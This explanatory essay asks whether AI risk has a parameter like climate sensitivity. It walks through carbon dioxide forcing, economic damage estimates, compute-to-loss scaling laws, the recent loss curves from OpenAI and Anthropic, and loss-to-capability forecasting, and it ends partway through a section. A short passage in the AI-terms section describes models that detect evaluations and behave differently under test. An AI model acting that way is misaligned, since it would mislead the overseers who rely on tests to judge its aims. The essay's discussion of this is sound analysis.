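# Whether AI risk has a counterpart to climate sensitivity

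## What climate sensitivity does, and what an AI counterpart would have to do

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in average global surface temperature after atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. Current estimates centre on about 3 °C. Climate sensitivity links the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, which instruments measure well, to how warm the planet gets, which people have reason to care about. Economists try to extend this link with a damage function, which estimates the economic or human harm that a given amount of warming causes.

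Arguments about the risks of advanced AI also rely on measured trends. Developers train their models with more and more computing power, the models do better on tests, and some researchers conclude that serious harm is becoming more likely. It is much less clear how to calculate the harm from the trend, with an error range. A sensitivity parameter is an estimated number, with an error range, that converts a change in a measured cause into a change in an outcome people care about. Climate science has one, and looking at how it works, and where it works badly, makes it easier to judge whether AI has or could have one too.

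### From carbon dioxide to warming

The climate argument starts with the concentration of carbon dioxide, measured in molecules per million molecules of air, or parts per million (ppm). Before industrialisation, the concentration was about 280 ppm. *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021), which summarises the physical-science volume from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), gives an average of 410 ppm for 2019. The concentration is now about 425 ppm.

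The next step is radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that a change in the atmosphere brings about before the surface has warmed in response. Its unit is the watt per square metre. For carbon dioxide a standard approximation is

forcing ≈ 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

where C is the new concentration, C₀ the old one and ln the natural logarithm. A doubling gives 5.35 × 0.693, or about 3.7 watts per square metre. The logarithm has a physical reason. At the wavelengths where carbon dioxide absorbs most strongly, the air is already close to opaque, so extra gas does most of its work at the edges of those bands. Going from 280 to 560 ppm therefore adds about as much forcing as going from 560 to 1,120.

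A planet that takes in more energy than it gives off warms until the outgoing radiation catches up. If nothing else changed, a doubling would take about 1.2 °C to balance. Other things do change. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a strong greenhouse gas; ice retreats and exposes darker ground; clouds shift. Climate sensitivity folds all these feedbacks into one number, S, and the calculation becomes short:

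eventual warming ≈ S × log₂(C / C₀)

Atmospheric carbon dioxide has risen from a preindustrial 280 ppm to 425 ppm. The ratio is 1.52, and its base-2 logarithm is 0.60, so the rise equals 0.6 of a doubling. At a sensitivity of 3 °C, that implies about 1.8 °C of eventual warming. The IPCC's "likely" range for sensitivity, 2.5 to 4 °C, implies 1.5 to 2.4 °C at the same concentration.

That 1.8 °C is the warming that would eventually result if carbon dioxide stayed at 425 ppm and nothing else in the atmosphere had changed. Allan and colleagues put the decade 2011–2020 at 1.09 °C above the late nineteenth century. The oceans absorb heat and delay the response. Sulphate and other fine particles from burning fuel (aerosols) reflect sunlight and offset part of the warming, while methane and nitrous oxide add to it. Allan and colleagues estimate that by the 2010s greenhouse gases had contributed 1.0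 to 2.0 °C of warming, and other human influences, mainly aerosols, had offset 0 to 0.8 °C.

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius made the first serious calculation in 1896, and got about 5 to 6 °C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide. The modern range dates from July 1979, when a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, at the request of the US National Academy of Sciences. In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues estimated how much warming a known rise in carbon dioxide would cause, and left aside how much fuel the world would burn. They were confident in their estimate of the forcing, about 4 watts per square metre per doubling, to within 25%, because laboratory measurements backed the calculation. The more realistic computer models of the day gave warmings of 2 to 3.5 °C. The panel used its judgement to widen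 that range to 3 °C, give or take 1.5.

The estimate has held up well. The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right* compares it with the record. Over the next four decades, carbon dioxide rose by about 21% and temperature by about 0.66 °C, which is what a sensitivity of roughly 2.5 °C would produce. This is only a rough check, because ocean delay, aerosols and other greenhouse gases also affected the temperature rise, and their effects only partly cancel. Still, the warming would be hard to explain if sensitivity were near zero.

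The estimated range for climate sensitivity, 1.5 to 4.5 °C, barely changed for forty years, and governments negotiated climate treaties during that time. The range is hard to narrow partly because of how sensitivity is calculated. It equals the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide divided by the extra power the planet radiates to space for each degree it warms. If the planet radiates an extra 1.2 watts per square metre per degree, sensitivity is about 3 °C. Lowering that 1.2 by 0.4 raises sensitivity to 4.6 °C, while raising it by 0.4 reduces sensitivity only to 2.3 °C. Modest uncertainty about feedbacks, especially clouds, therefore leaves a long tail of high values that is difficult to rule out.

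Combining different kinds of evidence finally narrowed the range. In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) used three that they judged largely independent: the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. Values under 2 °C fit badly with all three, and values above 4.5 °C fit badly with the amount of cooling in the last ice age. They combined the evidence with Bayesian statistics and reached a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C, which stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C when they varied their assumptions. In 2021, the IPCC's Sixth Assessment gave its best estimate of 3 °C, the likely range above, and a "very likely" range of 2 to 5 °C.

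These estimates still depend on judgement. Sherwood and colleagues write that each strand of evidence rests on structural assumptions nobody can prove, and that because they used climate models to interpret all three strands, a shared error could reinforce itself. They also replaced the classical definition of sensitivity with a more practical one, which extrapolates from the first 150 years after a simulated quadrupling of carbon dioxide to the point where the energy budget balances again. The latest climate models also give a wider range of sensitivities than the assessed range. Some run too hot, largely because of how they treat clouds, and the IPCC used the other evidence to reject their high estimates.

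### From warming to damage

Researchers can estimate the physical effects of warming fairly well. Allan and colleagues project that extreme daily rainfall will intensify by about 7% for each degree of warming, and that every additional half degree will bring clearly discernible increases in heatwaves. Researchers do not agree on how to convert such effects into a sum of money. Charney's panel did not try, and wrote that nobody could yet adequately project even the regional climate changes that matter for assessing socioeconomic consequences.

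William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for work on climate and growth, did try. According to The Economist's *Climate change presents major challenges in calculating its true costs*, an early rough calculation gave a loss of 1–2% of world GDP at 3 °C, which Nordhaus in 1991 called an "informed hunch". The present version of the same line of work is the DICE model, which links the world economy to the climate in a small set of equations. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, give its damage function as

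share of output lost = 0.003467 × T²

with T the warming in degrees above pre-industrial temperature. At 3 °C this comes to 3.12%. The figure has three ingredients. A synthesis of published studies supplies 1.62 points, and a separate study of tipping points, meaning abrupt and hard-to-reverse shifts in the climate system, adds 1 point. The remaining half point is the modellers' own allowance for whatever the literature leaves out. So about a sixth of the headline is openly a judgement call. Barrage and Nordhaus are frank about the state of things: they call damages the "thorniest issue in climate-change economics", calibrate the curve only for 1 to 4 °C, and attach a warning to its use beyond that.

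Pooling many studies has not settled the matter either. Nordhaus and Moffat (2017), in *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change*, fitted a curve through published estimates and got a loss of 2.04% of income at 3 °C, plus or minus 2.21, a range that includes zero. Howard and Sterner (2025), in *Methodology Matters*, used the same general technique and got a best estimate of 7.1 to 12.6% of GDP, depending on how narrowly one defines a catastrophe. They attribute most of the gap between their estimate and DICE's to which studies each team found, kept and weighted, and to their own decision to control for differences in method. Nordhaus knew of the split, and *Between Two Worlds* (2022) notes that his published Nobel paper used two completely different damage functions, one from each camp. Howard (2026), in workshop slides, still finds the disparity unresolved and adds that the US Environmental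 Protection Agency's 2023 estimates used the higher function.

Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, estimate much larger losses. Earlier statistical work compared each country's hotter and cooler years. Bilal and Känzig instead looked at years when the whole globe was unusually warm or cool, because of events such as El Niño and volcanic eruptions, and tracked world GDP afterwards. A shock scaled to 1 °C is associated with a 14% fall in world GDP after six years (95% interval 6 to 22%). They convert this to the effect of permanent warming, run it through a growth model, and find that GDP per person would be 53% below trend by 2100 if warming reaches 3 °C (interval 29 to 77%). When they apply the same method to local temperature, they get the small losses found in earlier work, so their larger estimate depends almost entirely on whether global temperature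 is the right variable.

Global temperature, and especially ocean temperature, predicts storms, droughts and extreme rain better than a country's own temperature does, which is a good reason to use it to estimate damage. The conversion is less well supported, because it assumes that the response to small, passing shocks also holds for large, lasting and expected warming. The result also implies that world GDP per person would be over 20% higher today without the warming since 1960, which nobody can check directly. The central estimate rose from 12% of GDP per degree in the November 2024 draft of Bilal and Känzig's paper to over 20% in the January 2026 revision.

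| Estimate | Loss at 3 °C | How the estimate arises |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus and Moffat | 2.04% of income | Curve through published studies, plus 25% for omissions |
| Barrage and Nordhaus | 3.12% of output | Synthesis of studies, tipping points, judgemental allowance |
| Howard and Sterner | 7.1–12.6% of GDP | Curve through published studies, with controls for method |
| Bilal and Känzig | 53% of GDP per person by 2100 | Response of world GDP to global temperature shocks |

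The rows are not strictly comparable. Bilal and Känzig count only the roughly 2 °C of warming after 2024, whereas the DICE curve starts from pre-industrial temperature. On the DICE curve, warming from 1 to 3 °C reduces output by about 2.8%, so using the same baseline for both slightly widens the disagreement.

One widely used estimate has since been retracted. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a study in *Nature* that put the cost of climate change at $38 trillion a year by 2049, with incomes 19% lower than they would otherwise be. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* recounts that a forum of central banks and financial supervisors had only just updated its climate scenarios with the study. Retraction Watch (2025) describes the two published critiques that followed. One found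 anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan and showed that, without that country, the projection was in line with earlier work. The other, by Christof Schötz, argued that the study understated its uncertainty and that the results were not statistically significant once this was corrected. The three researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. Their reanalysis gives a 17% loss with a wider error range, and the Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) announced that they would submit a new version. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the correction had not resolved the objection.

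The damage estimate adds more uncertainty than climate sensitivity does. If carbon dioxide doubles and the DICE damage curve stays fixed, varying sensitivity across the IPCC's likely range raises the loss from 2.2% to 5.5% of output. If warming is fixed at 3 °C and only the damage estimate changes, the loss ranges from 2% to 53%. Bilal and Känzig's own model shows a similar pattern in the social cost of carbon, the harm in dollars from one more ton of carbon dioxide. Varying climate sensitivity by a factor of two moves that cost between $600 and $2,400, while basing damages on local rather than global temperature lowers it from over $1,200 to $149.

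### What a sensitivity parameter needs

The climate chain has one strong link and one weak one, and comparing them shows which properties make a link strong. An AI counterpart would need the following properties, or decent substitutes for them.

- The cause comes in stable units. A part per million in 1979, when Charney's panel worked with 334 of them, is the same thing as a part per million now.
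- Researchers know the functional form, at least over the range that matters. Radiation physics supplies the logarithm for carbon dioxide. The square in the DICE damage function is an assumption that fits the literature. Sensitivity itself is not perfectly constant: Sherwood and colleagues cite evidence that the climate may respond more strongly when it is already warm.
- Independent lines of evidence agree. If someone found a fault in the nineteenth-century temperature record, ice-age evidence and cloud physics would still constrain the answer. Kotz and colleagues' projection had no such support when the Uzbek data failed.
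- There is a stated error range, and it is wide enough to cover the disagreement between competent teams. Damage estimates come with ranges too, but Bilal and Känzig's starts at 29%, above the 18.5% that Howard and Sterner reach with catastrophes and growth effects both included.
- Other causes convert into a common unit. Methane, nitrous oxide and aerosols all have a forcing in watts per square metre, which is how Allan and colleagues can add up every human influence in 2019 to 2.72, with a range of 1.96 to 3.48.
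- The outcome is one people care about. Global average temperature only half qualifies, since nobody lives in the global average. It earns its place because heat, rainfall and sea level follow it in ways that scientists can estimate.

A number could have several of these properties and still be of little use for judging risk. If a law precisely predicts a quantity nobody cares about, it has the strengths of radiative forcing but not the relevance of warming. An estimate of harm has the same problem as the damage function if there is no agreed form behind it.

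### The AI terms, and the AI chain

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which are programs that produce text and, with the right tools, write software or operate a computer. Training sets the billions of adjustable numbers that their behaviour depends on. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a physical quantity that a developer can count, and the nearest thing AI has to a carbon dioxide concentration.

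Most training has traditionally begun with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The result is called a base model. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is a base model's average error at this task on text it has not seen, so lower is better. It is calculated as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.0 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.9 means about 15%.

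Post-training covers everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. It turns a text predictor into an assistant or an agent, and it can add a good deal of skill without changing the base model's loss. Post-training is therefore a second cause of skill, separate from the loss. Climate scientists can put methane and carbon dioxide on one scale of forcing, and an AI counterpart would need a similar common scale for pretraining and post-training.

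Capability means what the finished model can do. Developers and outside testers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Because any single benchmark eventually becomes too easy, some groups combine many into a single score called a capability index. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has its own version (AECI). A time horizon instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human two hours. Unlike index points, hours have an obvious meaning outside the laboratory, but a time horizon still depends on which tasks the testers chose.

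The last step is harm. For misuse, the closest thing to a measurement is uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, such as making a pathogen or breaking into a power company's network. Some developers also set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will require stronger safeguards. The harm a given ability causes depends on who has access to it and how good the defences are, just as the damage from a heatwave depends on how people live.

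| Climate | AI | Unit on the AI side |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Training compute | FLOP |
| Radiative forcing | Pretraining loss | Average error per token |
| Warming | Capability | Index points, or hours of human work |
| Damage | Harm | None agreed |

The rows match only loosely, and misalignment risk, a large part of the AI case, has no row because nothing in the climate chain corresponds to an AI system's aims. Misalignment risk is the risk that a system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, with serious harm as a result. It is separate from the main chain because what a system can do and what it is disposed to do are different properties. Two models with the same compute, loss and benchmark scores could differ completely in misalignment risk, depending on their post-training. More capability plausibly raises the stakes if a model is misaligned, but it does not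 by itself determine the probability of misalignment, which could rise or fall as methods change.

Measurement is also harder here. A thermometer gives the same reading whether or not anyone is looking, but some AI models can detect when they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. A low rate of bad behaviour in tests could therefore reflect either good aims or good detection of tests. Measurement depends heavily on monitorability, which is how well overseers can tell what a model is doing or intends to do, and which may itself change from one generation of models to the next.

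## From training compute to pretraining loss

The relation between training compute and pretraining loss is the best-measured link in the AI chain, mostly for commercial reasons. A large training run is expensive and takes months, so developers want to predict how it will turn out before paying for it. They train many small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend the curve to the planned large model. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law.

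### The law and a worked example

Most later work starts from the law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022). At the AI laboratory DeepMind they trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They fitted the losses with

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

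L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A / N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B / D^b is the loss added by the finite amount of data. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these two terms shrink as the model and the data grow.

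*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) gives the fitted constants more precisely than the original paper did: E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, a = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and b = 0.2849.

The equation doesn't include compute, so calculating loss from compute requires two more rules, both given in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute C ≈ 6ND. For a fixed amount of compute, loss is lowest at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so D ≈ 20N.

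Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The size penalty is 0.085 and the data penalty is 0.142, which puts the loss at about 1.92. With ten times the compute, parameters and tokens each grow by a factor of about 3.16 (the square root of ten), to about 220 billion and 4.4 trillion. The penalties shrink to 0.058 and 0.102, and the loss falls by 0.067, to about 1.85. The model's typical probability for the correct next token rises from 14.6% to 15.7%.

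Another tenfold increase in training compute would lower the loss by only 0.047. Each tenfold increase removes about 30% of the loss remaining above E, so each reduction is smaller than the last. By contrast, every doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same forcing.

Besiroglu and colleagues doubted the original constants, so they reconstructed 240 of the data points from the published charts and fitted the same equation again. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. With these constants, the same tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.053 instead of 0.067. The two fits differ more in the long run, since unlimited compute and data could lower the 70-billion-parameter model's loss by another 0.23 under the original constants but only 0.16 under the new ones.

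The re-fit also resolves an inconsistency in Hoffmann and colleagues' results. Minimising the loss for a fixed compute budget gives an ideal model size that grows as C^(b/(a+b)). With the original constants, that exponent is 0.46, so data should grow somewhat faster than the model, but their main advice was to scale the two equally. They had estimated the balance in three ways, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) recounts that two agreed while the equation gave a different answer. The re-fitted constants give an exponent of 0.51, which is close to equal scaling.

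### Why this looks like a sensitivity parameter

The law has an explicit form and fitted constants, and it passed a test outside the range of the data used to fit it. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. The law implied that Gopher was far too large for its data, and that a model a quarter of the size, trained on over four times as much text, would do better with about the same compute. With the original constants, the law predicts a loss of 1.97 for Gopher and 1.92 for the smaller model. Hoffmann and colleagues trained the smaller model and named it Chinchilla. It had more than four times as many parameters as the largest models used to fit the law, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5%, over 7 points more than Gopher.

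This prediction was made before the expensive run, and the result confirmed it. But it was mainly about which of two models would be better, which is easier to predict than a loss value to two decimal places.

The advice has also held up under critical scrutiny. An earlier scaling law, published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, recommended a different balance between model size and data, and other teams later worked out why. One traced the gap to the compute used by the model's last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and the tuning of the training algorithm. Another found that much of the gap arose because the 2020 paper left some parameters out of its count. *Evaluating the Robustness* altered the inputs to the 2022 analysis in several ways and still got the original advice. The exponents, however, evidently depend on choices such as what counts as a parameter,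 whereas there is no such ambiguity about what counts as a molecule of carbon dioxide.

Extrapolation is less reliable than the good fits suggest. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Hoffmann equation with a rival on several collections of training runs. On one large collection, the Hoffmann equation accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss, yet its error far beyond the fitted range was about three times its error within it. Fitting the equation to fewer of the runs increased the error far beyond the range by a further factor of four. The rival equation removed most of the error when fitted to fewer runs, but with the full collection it was hardly better at long range. Several equations can fit the known points almost perfectly but give different predictions beyond them. No accepted theory establishes which equation is right, in the way that radiation physics establishes the logarithm in the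 forcing formula.

### A coefficient that drifts

The constants describe one training recipe, meaning a particular model design, training method and body of text. Developers keep improving all three, so the same compute results in a lower loss.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure the drift. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text that represented the state of the art, and trained models with different combinations of the two. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and better recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. If the gains multiply, a unit of compute in 2025 achieved as much as about 44 units in 2019. That is an improvement of roughly 1.9 times a year, as if the warming effect of a ton of carbon dioxide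 nearly doubled annually.

Patel and Han used about one sixty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, so the gains at the frontier may be larger or smaller. They could not compare models by loss, because a model does better on test text that resembles its training text. When the training data differ, a lower loss may only reflect a closer match. They used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, which gave noisier results.

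A single idea can change the coefficient abruptly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. In *N-gram hinted language modeling*, Brunborg (2026) cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model hints drawn from short sequences of tokens. By Brunborg's count, this gain was larger than all the earlier gains since 2025 combined. Tricks that work on tiny models often fail on large ones, so the result is only weak evidence about frontier models.

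Closer to the frontier, training recipes in use at the same time differ greatly in how much compute they need. The company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model with downloadable weights, using about one fiftieth of the compute. With the original Hoffmann constants, fifty times more compute would lower Chinchilla's loss by about 0.10. An outsider who knew only how much compute each company had used could misjudge the loss by about that much.

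Magic's advantage also depends on the test text. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, its recipe is 48 times as efficient on private code and 127 times as efficient on mathematical reasoning. Compared with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, it is 47 times as efficient on code but 15 times as efficient on mathematics. So even two named models have no single efficiency ratio, and a figure for "algorithmic progress" always depends on an unstated choice of text.

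### The loss series OpenAI published

Until late 2026 the leading companies did not publish their loss figures, so outsiders had to reason from small or open models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. Pachocki wants developers to adopt loss as a common measure for safety standards, and judged this more important than hiding from competitors where OpenAI stands.

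overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Later models got below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

All these values are far below 1.69, the supposed floor, E, in the original Hoffmann fit. They don't contradict that fit, because E depends on the test text and on how the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, divides it. Computer code is easier to predict than ordinary prose because it is full of repetition and fixed syntax.

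Two days after OpenAI's post, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models in the series, leaving out an unreleased internal one. On these lines, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, more than it fell on the fitted line over the previous three years.

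The scaling law shows how odd this is. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training recipe. If each doubling of it lowered the loss by the same amount, the loss could fall seven times as fast only with seven times as many doublings. A company that had been doubling its effective compute once a year would need to double it seven times a year, a 128-fold annual increase. Later doublings lower the loss by less, so the requirement would be higher.

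The figure of seven depends on how one fits the trend, and METR now gives a range of four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss also fell unevenly during the slow period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Most of the decline before 2026 was therefore the drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which took a year at most. The pace of 2026 is fast, but that earlier drop is a precedent for it, so the plateau between the two needs explaining as much as the recent decline does.

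A larger gap in the evidence is that OpenAI plotted loss against the date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the data but would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI used far more compute on an unchanged curve relating compute to loss or moved to a better curve.

### Why the fall sped up

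One possible explanation is that AI systems now do much of the research. If they help to find better recipes, effective compute could grow faster than it would with people alone, and the better models would then speed up the next round. The most detailed outside study of such an effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers a different company. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible readings. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes from the assessment that extra research labour has already produced a speed-up of about two times.

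Even if OpenAI had the same doubling, that alone would not produce a fall seven times as fast. OpenAI's own figures are also ambiguous. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a forum commentary on them, Grendel1209 (2026) notes that researchers' use of coding tools has risen by about 900% since July and that lines of code per contributor followed the same trend, but that the number of experiments per researcher, a closer proxy for research progress, has nearly levelled off. The timing also fits poorly, because the break in the loss series came in February, five months before that surge began.

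A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its computing hardware grew. A model known as Spud, finished around March 2026, then combined the improvements with the added hardware. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud and GPT-6.2 were five or six months apart, and outside estimates put a very large training run at three to four months, so there was time for further rounds of scaling. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation and criticizes METR's analysis for leaving it out.

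The catch-up story explains both the plateau and the fall, which the AI-research story does not. If it is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of delayed improvements and spare hardware, whereas if AI-assisted research is the main cause, the fast decline should continue or get steeper. The losses of the next few models will distinguish the two explanations better than any further study of the existing points.

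Measurement problems may partly explain the shape of the curve. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its held-out data set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve, but he is also concerned that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

For example, suppose a file of code takes 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer, and a model's loss averages 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. A new tokenizer with a larger vocabulary cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens. A model that predicts the file exactly as well still has a total loss of 900, but its average is now 0.947 per token. That increase of about 0.05 would cancel out more than two years of measured progress at the old rate.

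An uncorrected switch of this kind would have hidden some of the progress around 2024, so progress before 2026 would look too slow and the ratio of seven would be too high. It could not by itself produce a fall that began in 2026. A small test set adds random error, though much of that cancels when every model is tested on the same text. If much of the code is recent, newer models may also predict it better because their training data contain more code like it. These problems could shrink the acceleration, but they would have to be very large to remove it.

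### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which shows the company's loss curve beside OpenAI's. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, also led the 2020 scaling-law paper. Loss falls over time at both companies. According to Techkoll's summary of METR's analysis, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was relatively flat.

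This partly supports the catch-up explanation. A company that never stalled has no backlog to release, so its curve should bend less, as Anthropic's does. But Anthropic's curve still seems to bend, and OpenAI's delays cannot explain a faster decline at Anthropic. A common cause, such as larger computing budgets or help from AI, probably contributes at both companies.

The levels of the two curves cannot be compared, because the same model would have a different loss on OpenAI's code than on Anthropic's test text. Different tokenizers also change the average loss per token. A lower curve at some date therefore isn't evidence that a company has the better base model. Even the slopes are only roughly comparable, since loss on very predictable text has less room to fall.

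Stating losses in bits per byte, as Magic does, easily fixes part of this. It divides the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens, which removes the effect of the tokenizer. A shared test set would fix most of the rest, though every company would have to keep it out of its training data. Magic could run such a comparison because it chose models that anyone can download. Comparing the base models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which are not available for download, depends on the companies' cooperation.

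### How the link compares with climate sensitivity

The units of compute are about as stable as those of carbon dioxide. An operation in 2019 is the same as an operation in 2026, and loss is equally stable as long as the test text and tokenizer stay fixed. The functional form relating compute to loss is reasonably well known over the range researchers have tested, but like the square in the DICE damage function, it has no physical derivation.

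Many teams have confirmed that loss falls smoothly with compute, but they have all done it by training language models and measuring their loss. The relationship has no independent line of evidence comparable to the ice-age evidence on climate sensitivity.

Error ranges exist for single recipes. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate B at 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293, but errors in B and b largely offset each other, so the predicted losses are much less uncertain than either constant alone. Outsiders cannot calculate such a range for the next frontier model, because the companies publish neither the compute behind each model nor the constants of their current recipes.

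Effective compute is a common unit, much as watts per square metre are for greenhouse gases. Patel and Han used it to put better data and better model design on one scale. Converting improvements into effective compute is less reliable, as Magic's 15-fold and 47-fold advantages over the same rival show, and the conversion rate changes every year.

The link fails the last test almost completely, because nobody has a reason to care about average prediction error on held-out code. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

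## From pretraining loss to capability

A base model's loss doesn't determine what the finished model can do, as GPT-4o and o3 show. But among base models that share a training recipe, loss is often a good guide to capability. Researchers disagree mostly about how far this relation holds when the recipes differ.

### Forecasting a score in two steps

Early forecasts went straight from a model's size, data or compute to its score on a task. OpenAI tried this for GPT-4. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, recount that scores often had a noisy relation to these inputs, so many researchers split the problem in two. The first step uses a scaling law to predict the loss of the planned model. The second uses a curve, fitted to smaller models, that converts loss into a score on a particular task. A common form for the second curve is

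y = a × exp(c × L) + b

where y is the score or error rate, L is the loss, and a, b and c are constants that researchers fit separately for each task.

Suppose two small models have losses of 2.30 and 2.10 and error rates of 60% and 49% on a test. With b set to zero, the curve through these two points has c = 1 and a = 0.06. The original Hoffmann constants give a loss of 1.92 for a model like Chinchilla, which corresponds to an error rate of 41% on this curve. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to 1.85 and the error rate to 38%, a drop of about three percentage points. That drop per tenfold increase in compute is a sensitivity parameter, but only for one test and one way of training.

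The best evidence for the second step is a finding by three teams, cited by Lourie and colleagues, that models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, tend to perform about equally well on tasks once they reach the same loss. Radiative forcing is similar, in that a watt per square metre from methane warms the planet about as much as one from carbon dioxide. The finding depends on using the same kind of training text and on comparing the models before post-training makes their abilities diverge.

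### Sudden jumps

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger models have and smaller models lack. On some tasks, models below a certain size did no better than guessing, and above that size scores rose steeply. If abilities appear this way, the two-step method fails where it matters most, because the small models' scores contain no trend to extrapolate.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer gets credit only if ten tokens in a row are correct. A model that gets each token right 70% of the time gets about 3% of the answers right. At 80% it gets 11%, at 90% it gets 35%, and at 95% it gets 60%. The underlying skill improves steadily, while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. If researchers score individual tokens instead, the jump disappears.

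This explains many cases, but probably not all. Lourie and colleagues note that a different metric sometimes removes a jump, and cite later work in which some breakthroughs remained regardless of the metric. The smoother metric can also be the wrong one for judging risk. Someone who worries about malware wants to know if the model can write a program that works, and a program that is 90% correct usually doesn't work. If a task is known to need ten correct steps, a forecaster can predict the smooth quantity and calculate the jump from it. But for most real tasks, nobody knows how many steps have to go right or how independent they are.

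### How often the curves fit

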